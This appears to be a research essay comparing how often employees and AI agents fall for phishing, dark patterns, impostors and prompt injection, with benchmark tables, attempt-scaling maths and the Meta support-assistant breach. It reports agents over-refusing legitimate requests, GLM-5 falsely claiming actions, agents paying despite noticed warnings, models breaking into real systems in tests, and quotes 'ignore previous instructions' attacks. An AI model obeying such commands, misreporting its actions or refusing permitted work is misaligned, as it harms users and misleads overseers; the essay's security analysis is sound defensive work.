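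Warnings can have much worse side effects in conversations. With an added safety instruction, GPT-5.4 fell for one of the 160 Chinese tasks in *SEA*, down from 29. But it also refused 55% of legitimate requests from real contacts, up from 45% without the instruction, even though it could have confirmed them. Much of its resistance to impostors therefore seems to come from refusing people in general. For GLM-5, the same kind of instruction cut successful attacks from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the model's false claims to have taken action rose from 187 to 221.

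1Password also gave its agents a longer warning, a 1,200-word guide to thinking about threats. Critical failures fell from 287 to 10, and all eight models scored about 95% or higher on safety. (The introduction to Meller's article gives different totals, with six models and a fall from 65 to 2.) The guide doesn't mention any of the test scenarios, but 1Password wrote both, and some of the guide's rules closely match the traps. For example, one rule is to read content before sharing it, which is exactly what the meeting-notes scenario requires. Meller doesn't report how often the guide made agents refuse legitimate requests, so they may have refused more of them without the safety scores showing it.

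Checking a request is better than refusing it, because genuine requests can still go through. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B on simulated scams, rewarding it for verifying claims and penalising it for dangerous actions. The share of Chinese-language attacks that succeeded against it fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. It refused only 5% of legitimate requests and completed 77.5% of them after checking them. Attacks still succeeded more than twice as often as they did against GPT-5.4, but the trained model refused far fewer legitimate requests than GPT-5.4 did. It was trained in the same simulated world as the test, so it may do worse elsewhere.

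## Comparing people and AI agents on the same deception

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) compares people, who fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing attacks, with AI email agents, which can fail more than 97% of the time. The two figures come from such different tests that the roughly five- to elevenfold gap between them is almost meaningless as a comparison of how gullible employees and agents are.

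### Why the two figures don't match

Litvak tested 11 models on 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing, under ten different system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives its assistant, such as to work quickly or to be careful. The 97% comes from one small model, GPT-4o-mini, under a prompt that stressed efficiency. With a prompt that put security first, the same model let through under 1% of the phishing emails. Someone who quoted the lower figure could claim that AI is at least nine times safer than staff.

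Unlike the 97%, the human range doesn't come from a search for the worst case. A comparable test of people would use the most successful lure and send it on a day when their boss had told them to clear their inboxes by noon. The choice of lure alone moved the click rate at UC San Diego Health from 1.8% to 30.8%.

The emails also differed. Litvak chose real malicious links that are hard to detect, favouring ones hosted on trusted services such as Google Docs, and had a language model write an email around each. The people measured for the 9% to 20% figures did not see these emails.

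The two tests also measured different outcomes. The models had to answer 1 to proceed with an email's links or 0 to block them, so they couldn't resist an email by leaving it unopened, as an employee can. On the other hand, asking a model to judge an email partly warns it that the email may be malicious, and an employee looking for the agenda of the next meeting gets no such warning.

Litvak uses the contrast to argue that companies should test their system prompts before deploying an agent. The swing from 1% to 97% strongly supports that advice, even without the human figures.

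A fair comparison would give people and agents the same deception, task, information and number of attempts, and measure the same harmful outcome. This takes more than sending both the same email. *AgentPhishing* tailored its most successful emails to particular agents, so sending them to employees would probably make the employees look better at resisting deception than they are. Researchers also need to check that an agent can see the clues a person would see. Wu and colleagues checked this for their scam websites and found that 99.5% of the passages containing warning signs were visible and legible to the agents.

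### The same web pages for people and agents

The studies that come closest to meeting these conditions use dark patterns, which are web designs that manipulate visitors into choices they didn't intend. For example, a flower shop's website might pre-tick the box for premium delivery and rely on customers not to notice.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 web tasks, each with one such design, and another 100 tasks using saved copies of real websites. They recruited 200 people online and gave them the same instructions and interface as the agents, without mentioning the designs. They counted a design as successful if it got the person or agent to do what the designer wanted, whether or not the task was completed. Each agent tried each task ten times, but they averaged the results, so the extra tries didn't raise the agents' rates.

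On the 600 built tasks, the designs steered people 31.0% of the time and the six agents between 59.6% and 78.5% of the time.

| Kind of design | People steered | Agents steered |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (extra items or fees slipped into an order) | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Obstruction (obstacles to an action the site doesn't want) | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
| Forced action (an optional step that looks compulsory) | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |
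| Misdirection (confusing wording or layout) | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Urgency (countdowns, claims of low stock) | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Social proof (claims about what other customers do) | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |

The gap is widest for social proof and narrowest for sneaking, where one agent did slightly better than people. That agent's advantage could easily be due to chance, since each human figure is probably based on only about 100 attempts.

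The researchers also ran the built tasks on pages with the designs removed. No person or agent ended up with the unwanted outcome there, and every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks. So the agents were able to do the shopping, and the designs caused the errors.

The built pages may have been unfair to agents, because an AI agent tested each design during construction and its results could be used to make the design harder. The researchers ran only one round of this testing, to avoid tuning the designs to the agent. This is less of a concern for the copies of real websites, whose owners presumably designed them for human visitors. On those copies, the designs steered people 33.4% of the time and agents 55.0% to 71.4% of the time.

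Agents did worse than people even when the agents were warned. In one experiment, Cuvin and colleagues told four of the agents which kind of manipulation was on the page and how to avoid it. The designs still steered them 39% to 50% of the time, compared with 31% for people who had no warning.

### A study that found no gap

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *SusBench*. They inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into the live pages of 55 real websites as people and agents used them. The 29 participants, who thought they were in a study of online shopping, fell for 32.5% of the designs. The five agents' rates ranged from 31.7% to 37.6%, and a statistical test found no overall difference between people and agents. With so few participants, the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but not one as large as the one in *DECEPTICON*.

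People and agents fell for much the same designs. Hidden information, such as a fee that appears only after a click, worked on people 82% of the time and on agents 85% to 92% of the time. Preselected options worked on 56% of attempts with people and 63% to 87% with agents. Trick wording, such as double negatives, worked on 53% of attempts with people and 48% to 66% with agents.

The two studies' results differ most on social proof. In *SusBench*, people fell for it 9% of the time and agents 6% to 7%. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, which fell for about 6% of the social proof designs in *SusBench* and 94% in the other study, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

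The designs probably explain the difference. In Guo and colleagues' example, a page uses a claim about other customers to promote a free trial, next to a button labeled "No, thanks." The user never asked for a trial, so the agent can decline. In *DECEPTICON*, such claims can affect which product the agent picks. An agent told to buy an air fryer has to choose one, and it may prefer one because it is described as popular. People are more used to ignoring such claims.

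*SusBench* also shows that an agent's results depend heavily on what it can see. Guo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus a list of the page's buttons and links. The screenshot version avoided 84% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, while the version with the list avoided 47%, apparently because the list didn't attach the small "Advertisement" label to the button. The version with the list did better on pop-ups, avoiding 93% compared with 66%, because the list included close buttons that were hard to spot in the screenshot. A company could therefore change how its agent compares with people by changing what the agent sees, without changing the model.

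### People supervising an agent

Many companies plan to have a person watch the agent, so the relevant comparison may be between a person working alone and a person supervising an agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants used eight sites alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the tasks on the other eight. Participants could stop a recording if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

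People avoided more of the designs when supervising. Their average avoidance rate across the 16 sites rose from 72% to about 85%, and their rate for preselected settings rose from 33% to 80%. The paper reports that supervision helped on 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. On one site, which made registration look compulsory, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%, a difference of only one or two people because each condition had about 11 people per site.

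Much of the improvement came from Operator. When the researchers ran it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People working alone handled these five worst, avoiding them 33% of the time on average. With Operator, people avoided them 54% of the time. Being asked seems to help, but people still gave the wrong answer almost half the time.

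Stopping a task also counted as avoiding the design, so a supervisor who stopped the agent whenever it did anything unexpected would score very well but complete few shopping tasks. Supervisors also noticed less of what was on the page. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulative claims about the others.

Tang and colleagues found that people and agents made the same mistakes for different reasons. People skimmed pages or followed habits, such as assuming that a site would require an account. Agents prioritized finishing the task. In one task, the site added an extra item to the shopping cart. Claude 3.7 noticed the duplicate and paid for it anyway, whereas 70% of people avoided the trap. Some agents in *ScamWorld* also named a risk and then paid. People and agents with equal failure rates may therefore need different remedies, because a clearer page would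 help someone who skims but not an agent that has already read the warning.

### How far these results apply to employees

| Study | People caught | Agents caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, built sites | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, real sites | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
| Tang and colleagues, people alone | 28% | one run per site |

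The human rates are similar, at around three in ten, though this may be a coincidence because the studies were designed differently. The agents' rates vary much more. I think agents from 2025 were no better than people at resisting manipulative web pages, and sometimes far worse.

Dark patterns differ from the attacks that a help desk or an accounts department faces. A dark pattern is part of a site's own design, and nobody has to pretend to be a colleague or a bank. Cuvin and colleagues distinguish dark patterns from phishing for this reason. People also get constant practice with pop-ups and pre-ticked boxes. One participant in *SusBench* described closing pop-ups by instinct, even useful ones. Few people get that much practice with impostors, so the human advantage in *DECEPTICON* might shrink or disappear against an impostor on the phone.

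The participants weren't trained staff either. Those in *SusBench* were 18 to 37 years old, well educated and frequent online shoppers, and those in *DECEPTICON* were paid by the hour for tasks that took about two minutes. Their lack of training may matter less than it seems, since training changed click rates little in San Diego. A more important difference may be that they faced no consequences. Someone spending an imaginary person's money has less reason to read the small print than an employee who will have to explain the payment.

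### Newer models

The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and it isn't obvious which way the comparison has moved since. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models fell for more dark patterns, as did one model when it had more room to reason. Part of this may be an artefact, because the smallest model completed only 12% of the tasks, and an agent that gets lost on a website may never reach the dark pattern.

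More recent work mostly finds the opposite. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants on platforms with interests of their own, found that larger models were more faithful to the user. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked agents to buy the one product that best met a user's request, on simulated marketplaces that pushed other products through sponsored placement, fees revealed late in the purchase and similar methods. They found large gains from both newer models and more reasoning. On their general shopping site, GPT-5 never bought the right product, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 52% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with a lot.

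But on a larger catalogue of 2,112 products, even that model failed in all 50 runs with the steering on. Each time, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results. With the steering switched off, it found the best product in 90% of runs.

*CAVEAT* had no human participants, and these failures are a poor guide to how the model compares with people, since hardly anyone reads 88 pages of search results. The marketplaces also never misstated a price or a feature, so an agent could fail this test without believing anything false. The study's contribution is its matched control. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it, so most of the failures came from the steering rather than the difficulty of the task.

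Reasoning may protect models against some tricks and make them more vulnerable to others. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) adapted an experiment on human decisions to test six leading models. Reasoning made the models less likely to accept a default option but more likely to follow cues about what other people do. Cuvin and colleagues saw something similar when a pop-up urged Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy a particular air fryer. With little room to reason, the model closed the pop-up, calling it "classic marketing", and later chose a different product. With much more room, it also closed the pop-up but later decided the promotion might be a sign of quality and bought the promoted air fryer.

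There doesn't seem to be a published test that tries the same deception on employees and current agents, but one would be feasible. A company that already runs phishing simulations could send the same emails to copies of its staff's inboxes, each handled by an agent with the same access to files and colleagues as the employee. It could then count the passwords entered or payments made among the emails each side opened. For phone calls, it could give an agent a transcript of the caller's opening and have the same trained caller continue by text, though people would hear a voice and the agent would not.

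### Attacks that work on only one side

Even a perfect test of shared deceptions would leave out attacks that fool only people or only AI. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, describes a hypothetical drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but language models fall for commands of this kind.

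According to the essay, the worker resists deception through instinct, social norms and training, which together give people a sense of what is normal in their job and a habit of stopping when something feels wrong. A worker who isn't sure can ask the boss, whereas a language model "will just make the call". The essay concludes that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery, appeals to the crowd and false urgency that wouldn't fool a child.

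The essay's cash drawer example is convincing, but its general conclusion goes too far. Tan and colleagues found that agents were better at spotting phishing emails that demanded a quick answer than ones that looked like ordinary work. The agents in *SusBench* resisted fake social proof as well as people did, but those in *DECEPTICON* didn't. Operator stopped to ask its user about five of the 16 websites. The essay also concedes that people can lose their sense of what is normal, and mentions the caller who posed as a policeman to fast-food restaurants.

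OpenAI's account suggests that attacks like the cash drawer example are becoming less typical. Early prompt injections could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to AI agents. As models learned to ignore such orders, attackers began to put them in plausible stories, and OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks it sees now look more like social engineering. The company restructuring email described earlier worked in 50% of tests when the user asked the agent to research the day's emails and check every source about the process for new employees. A human assistant with the same instructions might well have sent the employee's details too. OpenAI, which sells AI models, expects that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a human agent could, but it gives no evidence for this.

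The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with human scams misleading. It argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models are built. This is a fair point about causes, but it matters much more to an engineer fixing the problem than to the person whose data the agent has leaked.

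We should leave commands that work only on a machine out of an AI's success rate if we want to know whether agents judge stories and people as well as employees do. But a company that wants to know what it risks by replacing a clerk with an agent has to include them, because attackers will use them.

Test results should therefore give the two rates separately. He and colleagues did this in their tests of agents that talk to impostors. In one version the impostor relied on an ordinary false story. In the other, the impostor also inserted commands such as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules and make the transfer. The results for the Chinese-language tasks include these:

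| Agent | Story alone | Story with inserted commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with a safety instruction | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |

With the safety instruction, GPT-5.4 rarely fell for ordinary impostors, but impostors who added commands succeeded nearly half the time. A company that tested it only against ordinary impostors would think it had almost solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 did better when the impostor added commands, perhaps because the commands gave the attack away, as they would to a human clerk. An average of the two columns would hide these opposite effects.

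Whether inserted commands made the attack on Kimi 2.5 more harmful also depends on the outcome measured. With them, the model gave in nearly twice as often (66.2% of tasks instead of 36.2%), but its average loss per task fell by a third, from 864 to 577 yuan.

The same reasoning applies to weaknesses that only people have. A clerk may give in because the caller sounds exactly like the chief executive, or because refusing a real boss could get the clerk fired. An agent that only reads text never hears the cloned voice, and it has no job to lose. We could leave out the voice and the threat of being fired if we're comparing judgement, but if we're comparing risk, we should include them in the human rate, just as we should include prompt injection in the AI's.

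Fear of a boss is harder to separate out than a cloned voice. The nurses who obeyed an unknown doctor knew that doctors became annoyed when nurses refused. An agent can also obey a claim of authority, such as a message that a manager has approved a refund, without a similar worry. A test of shared deceptions should include such claims because the same claim can work on both people and agents, though for different reasons.

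A comparison of risk should test people and AI agents against the attacks that work best on each, rather than the same mix of attacks. An attacker who learns that a help desk uses AI will stop cloning voices and start inserting commands. Of the two versions that He and colleagues tried, the story with commands worked better against GPT-6 (42.5%), and the story alone worked better against Claude Opus 4.6 (35.0%). GPT-6 looks much safer than Opus against ordinary impostors, but on this measure it does no better and may do slightly worse.

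Such a comparison needs new measurements of employees, because the tax agency's audits and Arizona State University's recorded calls all date from before anyone could cheaply imitate a particular manager's voice. Their results may well understate how often employees would fall for the best attack available now.

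## Repeated attempts and weaknesses shared by every copy

The rates compared so far mostly describe a single attempt, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that chance is 9.6% with ten attempts, 63% with 100 and 99.3% with 500.

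Real attempts are seldom fully independent. Some people are more careful than others, so fewer of them eventually give in than the formula suggests. Copies of an AI model are much more alike, so an attack that works on one may work on thousands.

### Many emails, many employees

In the San Diego trial, Ho and colleagues counted 147,901 emails, about 7.5 per employee, and employees clicked on about 12.7% of them. If every employee had the same 12.7% chance of clicking each time, 64% would have clicked at least once, but only 56% did. Using each lure's click rate instead of the average raises the prediction slightly, to about 65%, so the mix of easy and hard emails doesn't explain the gap.

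This is probably because some people are more prone to click than others. Suppose half the staff click on 4% of their emails and the other half on 21.4%. The average is still 12.7%, but only about 55% of people click at least once, because many of the clicks come from the same people. About 3% click four times or more, which is close to the 3.5% who did in the trial. The formula gives about 1% if all employees are equally prone. Employees who click more often aren't necessarily more gullible, since someone who reads every email has more chances to click than someone who ignores half of them.

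An attacker who keeps emailing one careful person therefore gains less than the formula suggests. But many attackers don't mind whose password they get. At Verizon's median click rate of 1.4%, an attacker who sends one email to each of 300 employees has a 98.5% chance of getting at least one click (1 − 0.986^300). If only half of those who click enter a password, the attacker still has an 88% chance of getting at least one password. To keep the chance of a click below 10%, the company would need a click rate of about 0.035%, or one click in 2,850 emails, whereas even the weakest lure in San Diego had a click rate of 1.8%.

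Differences between employees don't protect the company here, since one careless person is enough, but differences between emails might. The 1.4% is a median, so half of the campaigns had lower rates. An email that tempts only 0.2% of people has a 45% chance of getting at least one click when sent to 300 of them.

Failed attempts also hurt the attacker's chances if somebody reports them. Suppose a help-desk clerk gives in to 5% of calls and reports 20% of the others, and a report ends the attack. (The tax agency's 2007 audit suggests that 20% is, if anything, too high.) Even with unlimited calls, the caller has about a 21% chance of getting in before being reported. An AI assistant that gives in to 1% of attempts and reports none of the rest looks five times safer in a test of single attempts, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of success.

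### How success against AI agents rises with attempts

Some developers now publish success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts. These appear in system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer screen. Its 1,804 attacks come from public contests in which participants tried to make agents leak data, destroy it or send money.

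Older results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. The last column gives the formula's result if every attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
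| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1% |

Most measured rates are lower than the formula's, for much the same reason as in San Diego. Some scenarios are easy to break and others withstand nearly every attack, so later attempts are often wasted on the hard ones. Even so, a single-attempt rate is not very informative by itself. More than 95% of single attacks on Opus 4.5 failed, but most attackers who had 100 tries succeeded.

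The newer models have clearly improved, but the table can't show by how much because the benchmark's attacks have changed since 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

Other companies' models did worse on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Because contestants tailor attacks to the model they are targeting, Anthropic reports results only for models that the contests hadn't targeted. That makes the comparison fairer, but it is still one that Anthropic chose to publish.

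OpenAI has disclosed less data of this kind. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for robustness against attacks OpenAI already knew about, which was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed rose from 2% to 31%. The ten-attempt figures are only a rough guide, because the table above shows that real results can be far from the formula. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when the attacker types into the chat and higher ones when the attack arrives through tools and outside content.

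The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks. To test adaptive attacks, Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained a new version on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against every model. Some tests included probes, an extra safeguard that inspects outside content before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
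|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 with probes | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with probes | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with probes | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would have worked on Fable 5.1. But when an attacker had 200 tries, they changed the outcome in only two scenarios.

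Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. The attacking program practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. In tests on a computer screen, only two of 2,800 attempts by a Shade attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1.

In the coding test, when a filter flagged a request as too risky for Fable 5.1, it sent the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. This happened with about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those may have been milder, since the filter had already removed the most suspicious ones. For a company that uses the product, it makes no difference which model failed.

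Public contests can also produce reassuring results. Simon Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to extract a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of what a skilled attacker would send, which they probably weren't, the true success rate could still be about 0.06%. That rate would give an attacker a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. When the same model was operating a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded. Willison thinks training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

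### The same weakness in a thousand firms

The formula treats each target as an independent chance, which is roughly right for people but can be badly wrong for copies of a model.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a clerk who handles password resets, and each clerk independently has a 1% chance of having a weakness that a caller could exploit. An attacker who tries them all gets into about ten firms. If the firms instead all use the same AI model, and it has a 1% chance of having the weakness, the attacker usually gets into none of them and occasionally into all 1,000.

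| | 1,000 separate clerks | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that fall | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no firm falls | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that more than 100 fall | practically zero | 1% |

Each firm faces the same 1% risk either way, so a manager who looks only at their own firm has no reason to prefer the clerk. An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms should strongly prefer the clerk. So should a country whose hospitals all use the same assistant, since patients can go elsewhere if ten hospitals' systems lock up but not if every hospital's do.

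The 99% chance of no losses applies to only one possible weakness, and a model can have many. If there are 100 possible weaknesses, each with an independent 1% chance of being present, the model has a 63% chance of having at least one.

A 1% success rate can come from chance failures in individual copies or from a weakness that every copy shares. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so every attack may have a 1% chance of working on each copy. In that case, 1,000 copies behave much like 1,000 independent clerks, and an attack sent to all of them fools about ten. Alternatively, one attack in 100 may work nearly every time and the rest never. A test that sends each attack once gives 1% in both cases, but in the second case an attacker who finds the right message can use it on every copy.

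Real results lie somewhere in between. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each and no extra safeguards, and 29 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, the successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. They came from only ten, where 29% of attempts succeeded.

Attacks also carry over between models. Anthropic first developed the browsing attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and they still sometimes worked on later models. Gray Swan picked its 1,804 attacks partly because they worked on several models. Because of this selection, the benchmark can't show how common such attacks are, but it does show that the same message can still work against two firms that buy from different developers.

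Copies in different firms aren't identical. Companies give them different instructions, tools and filters, and Litvak's tests showed that instructions alone can make a very large difference. A firm can also enforce a rule with separate software that the model can't override. Any of these differences would leave fewer than 1,000 firms exposed at once.

People share weaknesses too. The vacation email in San Diego fooled nearly a third of the staff who received it. Help-desk clerks who follow the same bad procedure will make the same mistake, and one contractor may run help desks for many companies. But more than two thirds of the people who got the vacation email didn't fall for it, and any one of them could have reported it.

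### Practising in private

Anyone trying to deceive a clerk has to practise on real clerks, who may become suspicious, but an attacker who knows which model a company uses can often test attacks privately on the same model before contacting the company.

Suppose 100 firms use the same model, and an attacker has 1,000 different messages, ten of which reliably work on it. If the attacker sends each firm a different untested message, about one firm will fall for it, and the other 99 will have a suspicious message they could report. If the attacker first tries all 1,000 on a private copy of the model and sends only one that works, nearly all 100 firms may fall for it. Testing the model on all 1,000 messages would give an attack success rate of 1%, but the attacker's success rate against real firms could be close to 100%.

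OpenAI has shown that private practice can make an attacker much more effective. It built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it in its own copy of the arena from a public prompt injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red on different scenarios, so it hadn't simply memorised what worked in these. GPT-5.1 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and few criminals have OpenAI's resources. Still, anyone judging by the human attackers' results alone would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

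Practicing on a private copy is less useful when the attacker can't reproduce the rest of the system. The copy won't have the company's instructions or filters, and its tools may differ from the agent's. Keeping filters secret therefore gives a company some protection, but it shouldn't rely on secrecy if the public can talk to its assistant. Developers can also watch for customers who run thousands of attacks, but they can't do this with models that anyone can download, because attackers run those on their own computers.

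### The Instagram accounts

Meta's support assistant was open to the public in this way. The attack on it in spring 2026 is the clearest real case of one weakness affecting every conversation.

According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach dates from April 17, and Meta discovered it on May 31, more than six weeks later. By then, people were sharing instructions on Telegram for getting the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's account.

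Over that last weekend in May, hackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force (Krebs on Security, 2026). They also claimed to have taken short account names, which collectors prize, with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. SecurityWeek also names the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim and says criminals reportedly sold some of the accounts.

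Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users in that state, explains how Meta counted them. It included users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an outsider had probably accessed. Some of these users may have reset their own passwords after locking themselves out, so Meta calls the number an upper bound.

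In the letter, Meta blames the bug that let reset links go to any email address, not the assistant. If Meta is right, the case provides almost no evidence about how easily the AI model can be manipulated. An ordinary web form with the same bug would have exposed the same accounts, and so would a human clerk who typed the address into the same software and relied on it to check the address.

Schneier (2026) writes in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* that Meta has probably blocked this trick, but that there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class". He thinks chatbots based on language models aren't trustworthy enough for account recovery. If he is right, hackers will find other ways to trick the assistant even after Meta repairs the email check.

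Meta's account fits the known facts better. Nobody has described an elaborate deception, and a simple request worked repeatedly, as one would expect if the system had no check to get past. Schneier's warning may matter more for what Meta does next. Some people need account recovery because they have lost access to their old email address. If the software only sends links to that address, hackers gain nothing by persuading the assistant, but those people stay locked out. If Meta lets the assistant make exceptions for them, hackers will pretend to be such people, and the assistant's judgement will matter a great deal. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

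Automation contributed a lot to the scale of the attack, whichever explanation is right. At ten minutes a call, a single caller would need about 3,400 hours to get 20,225 resets from human clerks. The caller would also reach many different clerks, and any one of them could expose the attack by asking a supervisor why so many people were changing their email address.

### Repairs and records

The same uniformity makes a weakness easier to repair. On the day it discovered the attack, Meta switched off the assistant and cancelled every reset link that the faulty code had produced. It also required a security check before anyone could use an account that might be affected. No organisation can correct its staff that quickly. In San Diego, training barely lowered the click rate, and the tax agency's improvement didn't last.

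A software correction doesn't wear off in the same way, but the next update can bring new problems to every copy at once. GPT-5.5's robustness score was lower than its predecessor's. In an earlier version of the Shade coding test, 9.3% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.7% against the older Opus 5. The difference was mostly because the filter sent so many of Fable's requests to Opus 4.8. A downloaded model also stays uncorrected until the company that runs it installs the new version.

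A company that keeps its assistant's conversations can search all of them for signs of an attack. If a caller tries the same story on 40 clerks in different offices, each clerk may dismiss it as one odd call. If the caller tries it on an assistant 40 times, the logs hold all 40 conversations, and a program can find the repeated request. Once the company has recognised one successful attack, it can look for every other victim.

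Anthropic has carried out a very large search of this kind, though for a different problem. As its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes, the company looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked some of the relevant transcripts. The company then used a program to scan about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

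Logs are only useful if somebody searches them for the right thing. Meta presumably had records of its assistant's conversations throughout those six weeks, yet it discovered the attack only on the day the instructions began to circulate widely. Even afterwards, it couldn't always tell the thieves from the owners. Employees can detect an attack faster when one of them becomes suspicious, as the early reports of phishing emails at the logistics company showed.

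A company can try to get similar protection by having a second system monitor the agent, but the two may share a weakness. If the agent and the monitor each miss 5% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same attacks, 5% get past both. Anthropic pairs its probes with a separate filter that blocks dangerous actions, so one layer examines incoming content and the other examines what the agent is about to do. With both active, none of the 1,100 browsing attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.35%, at which an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

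## The argument that a human-level rate is good enough

A company that hires an accounts clerk knows that somebody may one day trick the clerk into paying a false invoice. It gives the clerk access to the bank account anyway. If the same company turns down an AI assistant that falls for such tricks no more often, it seems to be applying a double standard. The argument behind this complaint runs as follows:

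1. Organisations knowingly give employees access to money, records and passwords, although impostors fool some of them.
2. An assistant that does the same job and falls for deception at the same rate does no more expected harm.
3. An organisation that accepts a risk from one source should accept an equal risk from its replacement.

So an assistant that is no easier to deceive than an employee is good enough for that employee's job.

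In the strongest form of the argument, the rates for people and assistants cover the attacks that work best on each, including prompt injection for assistants, so an assistant can't pass just by spotting the emails that fool people. The argument doesn't depend on the human rates being good. Suppose fraudsters send a clerk 50 false invoices a year, the clerk pays 2% of them, and each payment costs the company $20,000. The clerk pays one false invoice a year on average, and the company loses $20,000. If an assistant also pays one a year, the company loses the same amount.

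### Who comes close to holding it

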